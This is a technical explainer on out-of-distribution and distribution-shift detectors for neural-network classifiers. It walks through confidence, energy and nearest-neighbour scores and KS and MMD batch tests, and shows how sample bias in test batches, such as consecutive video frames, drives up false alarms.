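# How sampling bias in test data degrades out-of-distribution detectors for neural networks

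## What out-of-distribution detectors do and what they assume about test data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector decides whether incoming data differ from a neural network's training data. Engineers run one alongside a deployed network to warn of inputs the network never learned to handle. Many detectors use a statistical test to compare groups of inputs, called batches, with the training data. The test assumes that each batch is a random sample, but in practice it seldom is. For example, sixty-four consecutive frames from a traffic camera show one street at one hour. The detector may then flag the batch even though the network classifies its images correctly.

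Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input x and computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each of its classes i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, sᵢ(x) = exp fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The standard theory assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from a training distribution with density p(x) over inputs, and the usual expectations about accuracy apply only to further examples drawn from that distribution.

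A classifier fails without warning on inputs from outside that source. It has no label for "none of these", so it assigns one of its known labels to any input, as Sun and Lampert (2019) point out in *KS(conf)*. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with 91% confidence.

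The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on wildlife photographs from a set of camera traps. Its accuracy was 91% on held-out in-distribution photographs and 31% on photographs from other traps. On NICO++, a collection of images sorted by setting, accuracy fell from 94% to about 25% in each of five new settings. One cause they discuss is shortcut learning. For example, a network for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays relied on hospital watermarks, which correlated with the diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

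### Scores for a single input

The simplest detectors score one input at a time and flag it when the score crosses a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a hypothesis test with a sample of one, where the null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, maxᵢ sᵢ(x), as a baseline detector, where a low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. This can work despite the 91% confidence on noise, because the detector only needs familiar inputs to tend to get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a random CIFAR-10 image got higher confidence than a random photograph of a scene about 95% of the time.

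The softmax step throws away the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the energy

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x),

where a high energy is the warning sign. They give the case of a CIFAR-10 network that received one image from its own test data and one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, which is no help at all. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

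A third score uses the encoding z(x), the vector by which the network represents an input in one of its last layers. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every encoding to unit length and measure

rₖ(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖,

the distance from the input's encoding to the k-th nearest training encoding. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. With k = 1, the version in Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' experiments, the score is simply the distance to the closest training example.

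Liu et al. and Sun et al. both set the threshold using only in-distribution data, so that a high fraction of it, typically 95%, passes. The other 5% are false alarms by design. This false alarm rate holds only if later in-distribution data are sampled the same way as the calibration data.

### Verdicts on a batch

Averaging scores over a batch of images can reveal a small shift that a single score would usually miss. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution and that a change of lighting lowers the network's confidence by half a standard deviation on average. A detector that tests each image separately, with a 5% false alarm rate, catches about 13% of the affected images, and it can catch more only by raising more false alarms. The mean of 64 independent scores has one eighth the standard deviation of a single score, so the same drop amounts to four standard deviations of the mean.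 At the same 5% false alarm rate, the detector then catches about 99% of the affected batches.

Sun and Lampert built their detector on this effect. It compares the confidence values in a batch with those in a reference set using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical two-sample test that checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) explores a related method that compresses the inputs before testing. Software for practitioners has also adopted the idea, and DataEval's documentation page *Distribution Shift* describes drift detection as a question about a whole batch. Testing batches is also practical because deployed systems often process inputs in batches anyway to save computation, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that the shifts that matter come in clusters, as when a cracked lens spoils every picture until it is replaced.

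But the detector responds the same way to a shift in the mean, whatever caused it. Suppose a batch contains only dusk footage, which was well covered in training, and the network is right about it but slightly less confident than on its average input. If the difference is half a standard deviation, the detector also flags such batches 99% of the time. Using batches therefore makes the detector more sensitive to harmless shifts as well as to the ones it is meant to catch.

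### Shift and sample bias

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two main kinds of shift with dogs. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. For example, the training photographs show dogs on grass, and the new one shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as a fox given to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats.

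Researchers disagree on whether a covariate shift should trigger a detector. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still classify it as a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the dispute to earlier work that counted every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution. It also describes a compromise, failure detection, which counts such an image as in-distribution only if the network classifies it correctly. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Framework for Distributional Shift Detection Under Sample-Bias*, want detectors to flag both kinds of shift, and argue that most practical systems also face a problem that is neither kind.

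Sample bias is non-random selection of test samples from within the training distribution. Let w(x) ≥ 0 be the relative chance that an input x, among all those the training distribution can produce, ends up in the batch. The batch then comes from the density

q(x) = w(x) p(x) / ∫ w(u) p(u) du,

or, leaving out the constant, q(x) ∝ w(x) p(x). Random sampling is the special case in which w is constant and q equals p. The formula is an old one in statistics, where, as *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) notes, w goes by the name of biasing or weight function. For an example, take ten classes that are equally common in training and a batch that contains nothing but trucks. Then w is 1 for trucks and 0 for everything else, and q is ten times p on trucks and zero elsewhere.

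Machine learning research has usually dealt with sampling bias in the training data. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008), for example, corrects it by weighting each training example by the inverse of its probability of selection. An OOD detector instead has a full training sample and a biased test batch. The weighting method also requires every input to have some chance of selection. The truck batch gives nine classes no chance, so reweighting its examples can't make up for the missing classes.

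In a biased sample, q is zero wherever p is zero, whatever w is. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes this property as absolute continuity of q with respect to p. A shift, by contrast, puts probability where p has almost none, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accordingly call an input out-of-distribution when p(x) ≈ 0. Zhang and colleagues call a whole distribution out-of-distribution if, for any fraction δ below one, some region holds more than δ of its probability and an arbitrarily small amount of the training distribution's. A biased sample can never meet that condition, since a region that is empty under p is also empty under q. By this definition, the truck batch is in-distribution, however lopsided it is.

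Ordinary cases are clearly either biased samples or out-of-distribution data, but the distinction can blur when a condition is very rare in training. If one training image in a hundred thousand shows fog, a batch of only foggy images is formally a biased sample, but in practice the network may have learned almost nothing about fog.

A test of the hypothesis that p equals q cannot distinguish a biased batch from an out-of-distribution one, because the hypothesis is false for both a batch of trucks and a batch of foxes. Given a large enough batch, a test that can detect every difference between distributions will reject the hypothesis for any w that is not constant. The usual terminology makes this easy to miss. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2025) define a distributional shift as any inequality between the training and test distributions, and infer that data arriving under a shift may count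 as out-of-distribution. That inference fails for a biased batch, whose distribution differs from the training distribution even though its inputs are in-distribution.

Sun and Lampert would not call the alarm a mistake. By their definition a classifier operates outside its specifications whenever its input distribution changes at all, and they give the example of a supermarket in which customers suddenly buy only cheap products. An outlier detector, which judges each product separately, stays silent. They want the alarm. A shop manager may well want it too, but somebody who runs the detector to learn whether to trust the network's labels gets little from it, because the network saw plenty of cheap products in training. (Accuracy can drop under sample bias, if w happens to favour inputs on which the network often errs. Those errors were already there in the held-out test, with a smaller weight.)

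Not every change in the inputs is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies networks for tabular data, reports four datasets on which five standard detectors responded strongly even though the accuracy gap stayed below about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for a harmful shift.

Sampling bias affects single-input detectors less than batch tests, but it can still change their overall false alarm rate. A truck's score does not depend on the other images in the batch, so an ordinary truck passes whatever else the batch contains. Suppose, however, that the 5% of in-distribution images above the threshold are all trucks. If trucks make up 10% of the data, the detector would flag half of the images in a batch containing only trucks. This is the highest possible rate at that threshold, because no image is more than ten times as likely to appear in the truck batch as in the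 full data. A batch test's false alarm rate can reach 100%.

### Counting the errors, and why benchmarks miss these

The false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution samples or batches that the detector wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of shifted ones that it rightly flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of in-distribution data that the detector accepts:

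balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate).

A detector that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and so does one that flags every batch. A detector that catches every shifted batch and has a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.975. If its false-positive rate rises to 0.90 while detection stays perfect, its balanced accuracy drops to (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.55, which is only slightly better than random guessing.

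The figure of 0.55 understates the damage for an operator, because real shifts are rare. Suppose ten batches in a thousand are shifted. At a false-positive rate of 0.05, the ten true alarms come with about 50 false ones, which a patient operator might tolerate. At a rate of 0.90, they come with 891. Sun and Lampert cite studies in which operators who faced many false alarms came to ignore the test or switched it off.

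Published false-positive rates are not always directly comparable, because papers differ in which inputs they count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count out-of-distribution inputs as positives, which gives the false-positive rate the meaning above. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as positives. So when Sun and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 29% for their nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, they mean that the detector accepted an average of 29% of the out-of-distribution images as in-distribution.

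Detectors' accuracy varies widely between datasets even without sampling bias. In Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the nearest-neighbour distance reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the camera-trap photographs but 0.54 on Office-Home, a set of images in different styles such as clip art and product photographs. Maximum softmax probability reached 0.90 on NICO++ and 0.52 on Office-Home. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier learns only to separate its own classes from one another, so its logits and encodings need not reflect that an input came from a different distribution. The paper concludes that the whole approach is misconceived. The scores near 0.5 fit this explanation, but the scores near 0.9 on some datasets make the conclusion hard to accept in practice.

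The standard benchmarks contain almost no sample bias, so they would not reveal a false-positive rate of 0.90 under such bias. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the whole official test set as their in-distribution examples. Zhang and colleagues used 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 45,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues observe that such held-out data closely resemble the training data, partly because developers often create them by random splits. This is a reasonable choice of test data for detectors that score one image at a time. Experimenters make the same choice for batch detectors, drawing in-distribution batches at random from the held-out split. This makes w constant and q equal to p, so the false-positive rate is close to whatever level the experimenter set.

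Random drawing makes heavily skewed batches very unlikely. In a random batch of 64 images from ten equally common classes, the chance that even one class is missing is about 1%, and the chance that all 64 images belong to one class is about 1 in 10⁶³. A benchmark that draws images this way will almost certainly never produce a batch of only trucks, though a camera beside a motorway might produce one every few minutes. Reforms of the benchmarks have mostly addressed other problems. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, criticises the older sets for low resolution and contamination, which are faults in the images themselves. The "full-spectrum" setting of Zhang and colleagues adds covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution side, which changes how the images look but not how they are grouped into batches.

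A false-positive rate measured on random batches can go on to corrupt other estimates. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use a detector to estimate how often shifts occur in service, and from that how accurate the network currently is. If t is the share of batches flagged, they estimate the share truly shifted as

(t − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate),

which assumes, as they note, that both rates stay constant. Put in a detection rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 from a benchmark, and let sample bias push the real false-positive rate to 0.90 in a week without a single shift. The formula then returns 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89% of batches shifted. With the camera-trap accuracies of 91% and 31%, the estimated accuracy of the network would be about 37%, in a week when it may well have gone on getting 91% right.

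## How statistical tests on network encodings detect a shift

A batch detector compares two tables of numbers. To build the first, the engineer runs the network on every image in the reference set and stores the encodings, with one row per image and one column per dimension. When a batch arrives, the detector builds a second table in the same way. It then runs a two-sample test on the tables, either column by column or on whole rows at once, to get a statistic that measures how different they are. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the whole batch. The engineer chooses this threshold in advance so that the detector flags only, say, 5% of random batches from the training distribution.

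Encoding the images first gives the tests fewer numbers to compare. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and some tests lose much of their power in so many dimensions. But encoding can also hide a shift, because different images can have the same encoding. For example, a network that ignores colour gives the same encodings if the camera gets stuck in black and white. *Failing Loudly* accepts this risk, arguing that such shifts should be extremely rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose.

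### Testing one dimension at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on a single column. Let Fₙ(z) be the share of the batch's n values that are at or below z, and let Gₘ(z) be the same share for the m values in the reference set. These are the two cumulative distributions, and the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |Fₙ(z) − Gₘ(z)|.

If 40% of the reference values are below 0.3 but 60% of the batch values are, then D is at least 0.20.

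Two random samples from the same distribution also show a gap, just by chance. For continuous data, the size of these chance gaps doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so the same threshold works for every column. For large samples it is approximately

c(α) × √((n + m) / (nm)), with c(α) = √(−½ ln(α/2)),

where α is the false alarm rate the engineer wants. At α = 0.05, c is 1.358. For a batch of 100 images and a reference set of 10,000, the square root is about 0.1005 and the threshold is about 0.136. If the values follow a normal distribution, moving the mean by about a third of a standard deviation opens a gap of that size.

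Testing more columns of an encoding raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 32 independent columns has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of columns, which lowers each column's false alarm rate to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. This raises c to 1.89 and the threshold to about 0.19. The detector flags the batch if any column exceeds this threshold. For normally distributed values, a column's mean now has to move by about half a standard deviation for the column to exceed it.

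The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% no matter how the columns depend on one another. When columns are strongly correlated, it is stricter than necessary, which makes the detector miss some shifts. The threshold rises slowly with the number of columns, though, and would be only about 0.24 in this example even with 3,072 columns.

### Testing all dimensions together

Column-by-column tests cannot detect a change that affects only the relationship between columns. Suppose that two dimensions of the encoding rise and fall together in the reference set, but in the batch one rises when the other falls. Each column may still have the same distribution as before, and the KS test would then miss the shift.

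Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* on five families of artificial data streams, where the relationship between the inputs and the label changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. Every test received both the inputs and the label. The column-by-column KS test missed all the changes in two of the five families, while the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole rows, caught the changes in all five.

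The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. Imagine giving every encoding a score with some smooth function, and then searching for the function whose average score differs most between the batch and the reference set. The MMD is that largest difference, over all functions in a certain class of limited size. The search turns out to be unnecessary, because the answer depends only on a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures the similarity of two encodings:

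MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two independent draws from the batch's distribution, y and y′ are two from the reference distribution, and E is the average. A common kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical encodings and close to 0 for distant ones. *Failing Loudly* sets σ to the median distance between points in the combined samples. If the average kernel value is 0.34 within the batch, 0.30 within the reference set and 0.28 between the two, then MMD² is 0.34 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.08. When the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

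The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that with a Gaussian kernel like the one above, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a linear kernel, the MMD compares only the means, so it can be zero even when the distributions differ in other ways.

The MMD's threshold has no simple formula, so detectors usually find it by shuffling. The detector pools the batch with the reference set, randomly splits the pool into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. After several hundred shuffles, it flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. This procedure is valid only if, without a shift, every image in the pool was equally likely to end up in the batch, which again assumes random sampling.

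The MMD also takes a lot of computation because it requires the similarity of every pair of images. With 10,100 images in total, the similarity matrix has about 102 million entries.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared many versions of this pipeline in *Failing Loudly*, which became the usual starting point for later work. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The detector compared held-out validation images with 10 to 10,000 test images to which the experimenters had applied a known change. Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in 2026 and got similar figures.

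The changes included random noise, rotations and zooms, each at three strengths. They also included adversarial perturbations, which are tiny alterations designed to mislead the classifier, and the removal of images of one class. Some tests combined two changes. Each change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images, and the experimenters repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

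The experimenters also tried several ways of encoding the images. Some, such as principal components, random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it), did not use the classifier and produced 32 numbers per image. The classifier's softmax outputs gave ten numbers, one for each class. As a baseline, they ran the tests on raw pixels.

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best overall. The table below gives the share of shifts that each of three combinations detected at a significance level of 5%.

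| Test images | Softmax outputs, KS | Raw pixels, KS | Untrained autoencoder, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.72 | not run |

Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With 50 images, the softmax detector caught 78% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it caught only 54% of the small ones. Detection rates also depended on the share of images affected. With 50 test images, the rate was 61% when the change affected all of them and 24% when it affected a tenth.

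An earlier theorem explains why the classifier's outputs worked so well in one case, where only the class frequencies change. If the classifier's pattern of confusions between classes meets a mild mathematical condition, any change in those frequencies also changes the distribution of its outputs. The theorem doesn't apply to noise or rotation, and the experimenters were surprised that the method worked there too.

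Having fewer columns helps, but probably not by much. For a batch of 100 and a reference set of 10,000, the corrected threshold is 0.17 with ten columns and 0.24 with the 3,072 columns of a CIFAR-10 image. Training probably matters more, because it concentrates the information that distinguishes the classes into the network's ten outputs. A disturbance that changes each pixel only slightly can then change some of these outputs a lot.

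The exact probabilities matter, since the detection rate with 50 images fell from 0.47 to 0.12 when the detector used only the predicted labels. The advantage of softmax outputs also depends on the test. With MMD instead of KS, they reached only 0.25 at 50 images, compared with 0.40 for the untrained autoencoder. The result therefore supports pairing softmax outputs with KS, but it doesn't show that classifier outputs are always the best encoding.

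### Testing only the network's confidence

Sun and Lampert reduce each image to a single number, the network's confidence in its predicted class, so they don't need the Bonferroni correction. Their detector, KS(conf), records the confidences of a set of validation images, then converts each new image's confidence into its relative rank among them, from 0 to 1. For example, a confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.40 if 40% of the validation images had lower confidence. If the distribution of images hasn't changed, the ranks of new images are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

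For a batch of m images with ranks Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Zₘ, the KS statistic is the largest value, over all k, of Zₖ − (k − 1)/m and k/m − Zₖ. When the validation set is much larger than the batch, the threshold is approximately √(−½ ln(α/2)/m). At a false alarm rate α of 1%, the threshold is 0.163 for 100 images. If 60 of the 100 have ranks below 0.40, the statistic is at least 0.20 and the detector flags the batch. The detector might not flag a batch of 50 with the same proportions, because the threshold rises to 0.230.

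The KS gap limits how well a confidence threshold can separate individual shifted images from in-distribution ones. Suppose a detector flags every image with a confidence below t. Its detection rate is the share of shifted images below t, and its false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution images below t. The difference between the two rates is the gap between the cumulative distributions at t. If the largest gap is 0.15, no choice of t can make the detection rate more than 0.15 higher than the false-positive rate. A batch test can still detect the same gap reliably if it has enough images.

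Sun and Lampert found limits of this kind in practice. They ran five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on photographs of ten kinds of animal absent from those classes. For each network, they estimated that no test on the network's confidence on a single image could have a detection rate more than 0.2 above its false-positive rate. KS(conf) detected the mixture of all ten animals reliably with batches of 1,000 to 5,000 images, whereas batches of 50 to 100 were enough for video frames from another dataset.

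A simpler test, which flags a batch when its average confidence is too low, failed completely on four of the ten animals, including bobcats, when they appeared one at a time. The training data contained no bobcats, but the networks' confidence was higher on bobcats than on familiar images. KS(conf) detected all ten animals because it responds to any change in the distribution of confidences, including a rise. It also flagged batches of just 30 copies of the same image, as a frozen camera would produce.

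The false alarm rate stayed close to the target for every batch size tested, from 1 to 1,000, but all the batches were drawn at random from ImageNet's test images.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, designed a detector that doesn't go back to the reference set for every batch, which they call a window. The detector treats the network as if it could decline to answer when its confidence is too low. The network's coverage is the share of images it would answer. The detector uses the reference set to choose a series of confidence thresholds for coverages from 10% upwards, and for each threshold it computes a lower bound that the true coverage on in-distribution data should exceed with high probability. It then measures the coverages in each new window and averages the amounts by which they fall below the bounds.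 If that average is significantly greater than zero, it raises an alarm.

After this preparation, the detector needs only a few thresholds and bounds, however large the reference set was. In a simulation with a million reference images, a decision took about half a millisecond, compared with 95 seconds for KS tests on the softmax outputs.

The new detector was also more accurate on most window sizes. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen shifted window as more suspicious than an unshifted one (0.5 is chance). With a ResNet-50 network and a range of shifts applied to ImageNet, their detector scored 0.78 for windows of 10 images and 0.95 for windows of 50, while KS tests on the softmax outputs scored 0.61 and 0.87. At 500 images and above, the scores hardly differed.

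The AUROC overstates how well the detector would work in use on the smallest windows. When the threshold let 95% of unshifted 10-image windows pass, 84% of shifted ones passed too. With 50-image windows, that figure fell to 17%. The detector can also miss shifts that raise confidence, because its bounds are lower limits on coverage and a window with unusually high confidence violates none of them. A batch of bobcats, for example, could well pass as unshifted.

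### The approach in current use

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried three open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, on aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained three networks on one collection of scenes and tested them on two others, using only the classes the collections shared. On the harder of the two, a ResNet-18 network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%.

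Eight detectors from Alibi-Detect and NannyML were run on the encodings from the layer just before the classification output, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection rates generally rose with window size, but the detectors differed greatly in how many images they needed. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, already had consistently high detection rates at 16 images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions overlap, had a low detection rate with small windows and improved as they grew. A detector's performance could also change considerably with the network or the set of photographs.

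Six detectors from PyTorch-OOD, which score one image at a time, did worse, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 on the harder collection. But they can respond immediately, while a window test has to wait for its window to fill. At one image per second, a window of 64 images takes about a minute to fill, and Almansour and Tonguz did not include this wait in their measurements.

The main comparison of the window tests counts only how many shifted windows each test flagged, so a test that flagged every window would get a perfect score. The results show that modern encodings contain a strong enough signal to detect a shift from a small window, but not whether false alarms would be rare enough for an operator to tolerate.

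Pullu and colleagues measured false alarms on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, into which they introduced artificial changes. The Bonferroni-corrected KS test flagged every window, including all the unchanged ones. They traced these false alarms to columns that resemble ID numbers, combined with taking the first rows of each sample instead of random ones. A faster approximation of the MMD, with a threshold calibrated on unchanged windows, detected 80% of the windows with strong changes and wrongly flagged about 3% of the unchanged ones. It could not reliably distinguish windows with weak changes from unchanged ones.

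### Why larger batches pick up every difference

As a batch grows, chance produces a smaller gap between two samples from the same distribution, so the threshold shrinks too. With a reference set of 10,000, the 5% threshold for a single column is 0.136 for a batch of 100, 0.045 for a batch of 1,000 and 0.019 for a batch of 10,000. A real difference between the distributions does not shrink, so the detector will usually miss a true gap of 0.03 at 1,000 images and usually flag it at 10,000.

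With enough data on both sides, the test rejects equality for any true gap, however small. Statisticians call such a test consistent. Sun and Lampert count this as an advantage of the KS test, and *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) establishes the same property for the MMD with suitable kernels. Liu and Gandy describe the drawback that real-world distributions are almost never exactly equal, so a test of exact equality will eventually reject it as the data grow.

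Neither D nor the MMD measures whether the network makes more mistakes, so a less harmful shift can be easier to detect. In the experiments by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, a slight zoom-out lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The KS tests on softmax outputs detected this shift with an AUROC of 0.61 at 50 images, 0.91 at 200 and 1.00 at 500. An adversarial perturbation lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, but the AUROC for it was only 0.80 at 200 images.

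*Failing Loudly* gives an even clearer example using COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, each shown from many angles. Photographs from angles of 0° to 175° served as reference data, and the rest served as test data. The detector found a clear shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

The detector also flagged a shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, a split that researchers generally treat as random. Many of the images that stood out were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. The difference is hard to see and did not harm the classifier.

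One response is to stop testing for exact equality. Liu and Gandy discuss robust tests, which raise an alarm only if the difference between the distributions exceeds a margin that the user chooses in advance. The tests they develop are equivalence tests, which instead check for evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin. With a robust test, a larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the difference without raising an alarm over every trivial difference. This would help with differences as small as the slant of the sixes. It would not help with COIL-100, where the difference was large but harmless, because a margin wide enough to ignore that difference could also hide harmful shifts of the same size.

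## Why test samples from one time window look like a shift

A camera records frames in order, so the easiest batch to collect is a set of consecutive frames, which resemble one another. A minute of video has one kind of weather and one position of the sun, while the training set may cover a whole year. The same is true of readings from most sensors. In *Addressing Generalization Failure in Deep Detection Models for Fishing Trawler Video Analytics*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues call the resulting sampling bias unavoidable in video.

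In a random sample, the images all come from the same distribution and are independent of one another. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) distinguishes the two ways a stream can violate this. The data are not identically distributed if conditions change over time, and they are not independent if each reading depends on earlier ones, even when conditions never change. A time window usually has both problems because its composition differs from that of the training data and its frames carry less information than the same number of independent frames would. Either problem alone can cause false alarms.

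### When the composition differs

Suppose half the training images show daytime and half show night, and one column of the encodings is below zero for daytime images and above zero for night images. A batch collected in midsummer is 70% daytime. At zero, the cumulative distribution is 0.50 for the reference set and 0.70 for the batch, so the KS statistic D is 0.20. With a large reference set, the 5% threshold for a batch of n images is about 1.358/√n, which falls below 0.20 once n exceeds about 46.

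Collecting more data from the same time window makes the alarm more certain. Suppose the detector picks its images at random from the midsummer footage, so that they are independent and only the mix of day and night images is off. The surplus of daytime images alone triggers an alarm in 57% of batches of 50, 92% of batches of 100 and practically all batches of 200. An operator who doubts the alarm and gathers more of the same footage will only get a smaller p-value. If the window contains no night images, D is 0.50, and eight images are enough to trigger an alarm.

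Few columns separate two conditions perfectly. In general, the gap at any value z is the difference in proportions multiplied by the gap between the conditions:

F_batch(z) − F_ref(z) = (0.70 − 0.50) × (F_day(z) − F_night(z)).

If the largest gap between day and night is 0.6 instead of 1, D is 0.12 and it takes about 128 images to trigger the alarm. The Bonferroni correction also only delays the alarm. With 32 columns, one of which separates day from night perfectly, the correction raises the batch size needed to trigger it from about 46 to about 90. The MMD behaves the same way, because its value for this batch is 0.20 times the MMD between day and night.

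The calculation works for any biased selection. Let w(x) again be the relative chance that input x ends up in the batch, and let v(x) be its value in one column of the encodings. Among the selected inputs, the share with values at or below z is E[w(x) · 1(v(x) ≤ z)] / E[w(x)], where E is the average over the training distribution and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the unweighted share gives

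F_batch(z) − F_ref(z) = Cov(w(x), 1(v(x) ≤ z)) / E[w(x)].

In the example, w is 1.4 for daytime images and 0.6 for night images, and the covariance at z = 0 is 0.20. The gap is zero at every z only if an image's chance of selection is uncorrelated with whether its value falls below z. So if a column carries information about whatever governed the selection, a large enough batch will set off an alarm. This holds whether w favours an hour, a class or any other part of the training distribution.

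Under a standard definition of drift, a detector that flags a batch from one time window is correct. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data streams, lists several equivalent conditions for drift, including that the data and the time of collection are statistically dependent, and that the distribution at some times differs from the average over all times. Data from a camera that records both day and night meets these conditions from the first day, even if the camera never records anything new.

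Pullu and colleagues found such a case in the Trendyol data. They cut the table into 50 consecutive buckets and compared each with the same reference sample. Every test they used responded strongly to one bucket that they had not altered. Their fast version of the MMD gave it a value about 20 times the average for unchanged buckets. They attribute the spike to daytime traffic patterns at the edge of the period the bucket covered. They kept this bucket in the data they used to calibrate the alarm threshold, and it largely determined that threshold. Harmless variation over time can therefore also make a detector less sensitive to real shifts.

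The KS test's false alarms on the same table were far above the threshold. On the columns that resemble ID numbers, D was about 0.20 in every bucket, against a threshold of about 0.02 for samples of that size. The artificial changes produced a gap of only about 0.06. The exact MMD, run on small subsamples, wrongly flagged 98.4% of the unchanged buckets, which Pullu and colleagues tentatively attribute to kernel widths that varied from bucket to bucket. They have not yet repeated the KS test with matched samples or without the ID columns, so it is unknown how much sampling alone contributed.

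### How much information a window carries

Dependence between samples can cause false alarms even when the composition is right on average. Suppose an operator picks ten moments at random from the whole training period and records 50 consecutive frames at each. Every moment is equally likely to be picked, but the 500 frames show only ten scenes. If seven of these are in daylight, the batch is 70% daytime by chance. An imbalance that large would almost never occur in 500 independent frames.

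Statisticians have the same problem when they study whole school classes instead of individual pupils. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, explain the usual correction. For n frames in clips of b frames each, it gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (b − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between frames of the same clip, which equals the share of the total variance that lies between clips. It is 0 if frames from the same clip are no more alike than frames from different clips, and 1 if all frames in a clip have the same value. With r = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 500 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

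The denominator comes from the variance of a sum. If each frame's value has variance σ², the sum of b independent values has variance bσ². If the values are correlated, each of the b(b − 1) ordered pairs of frames adds a covariance of rσ², so the variance of the sum is bσ²(1 + (b − 1)r).

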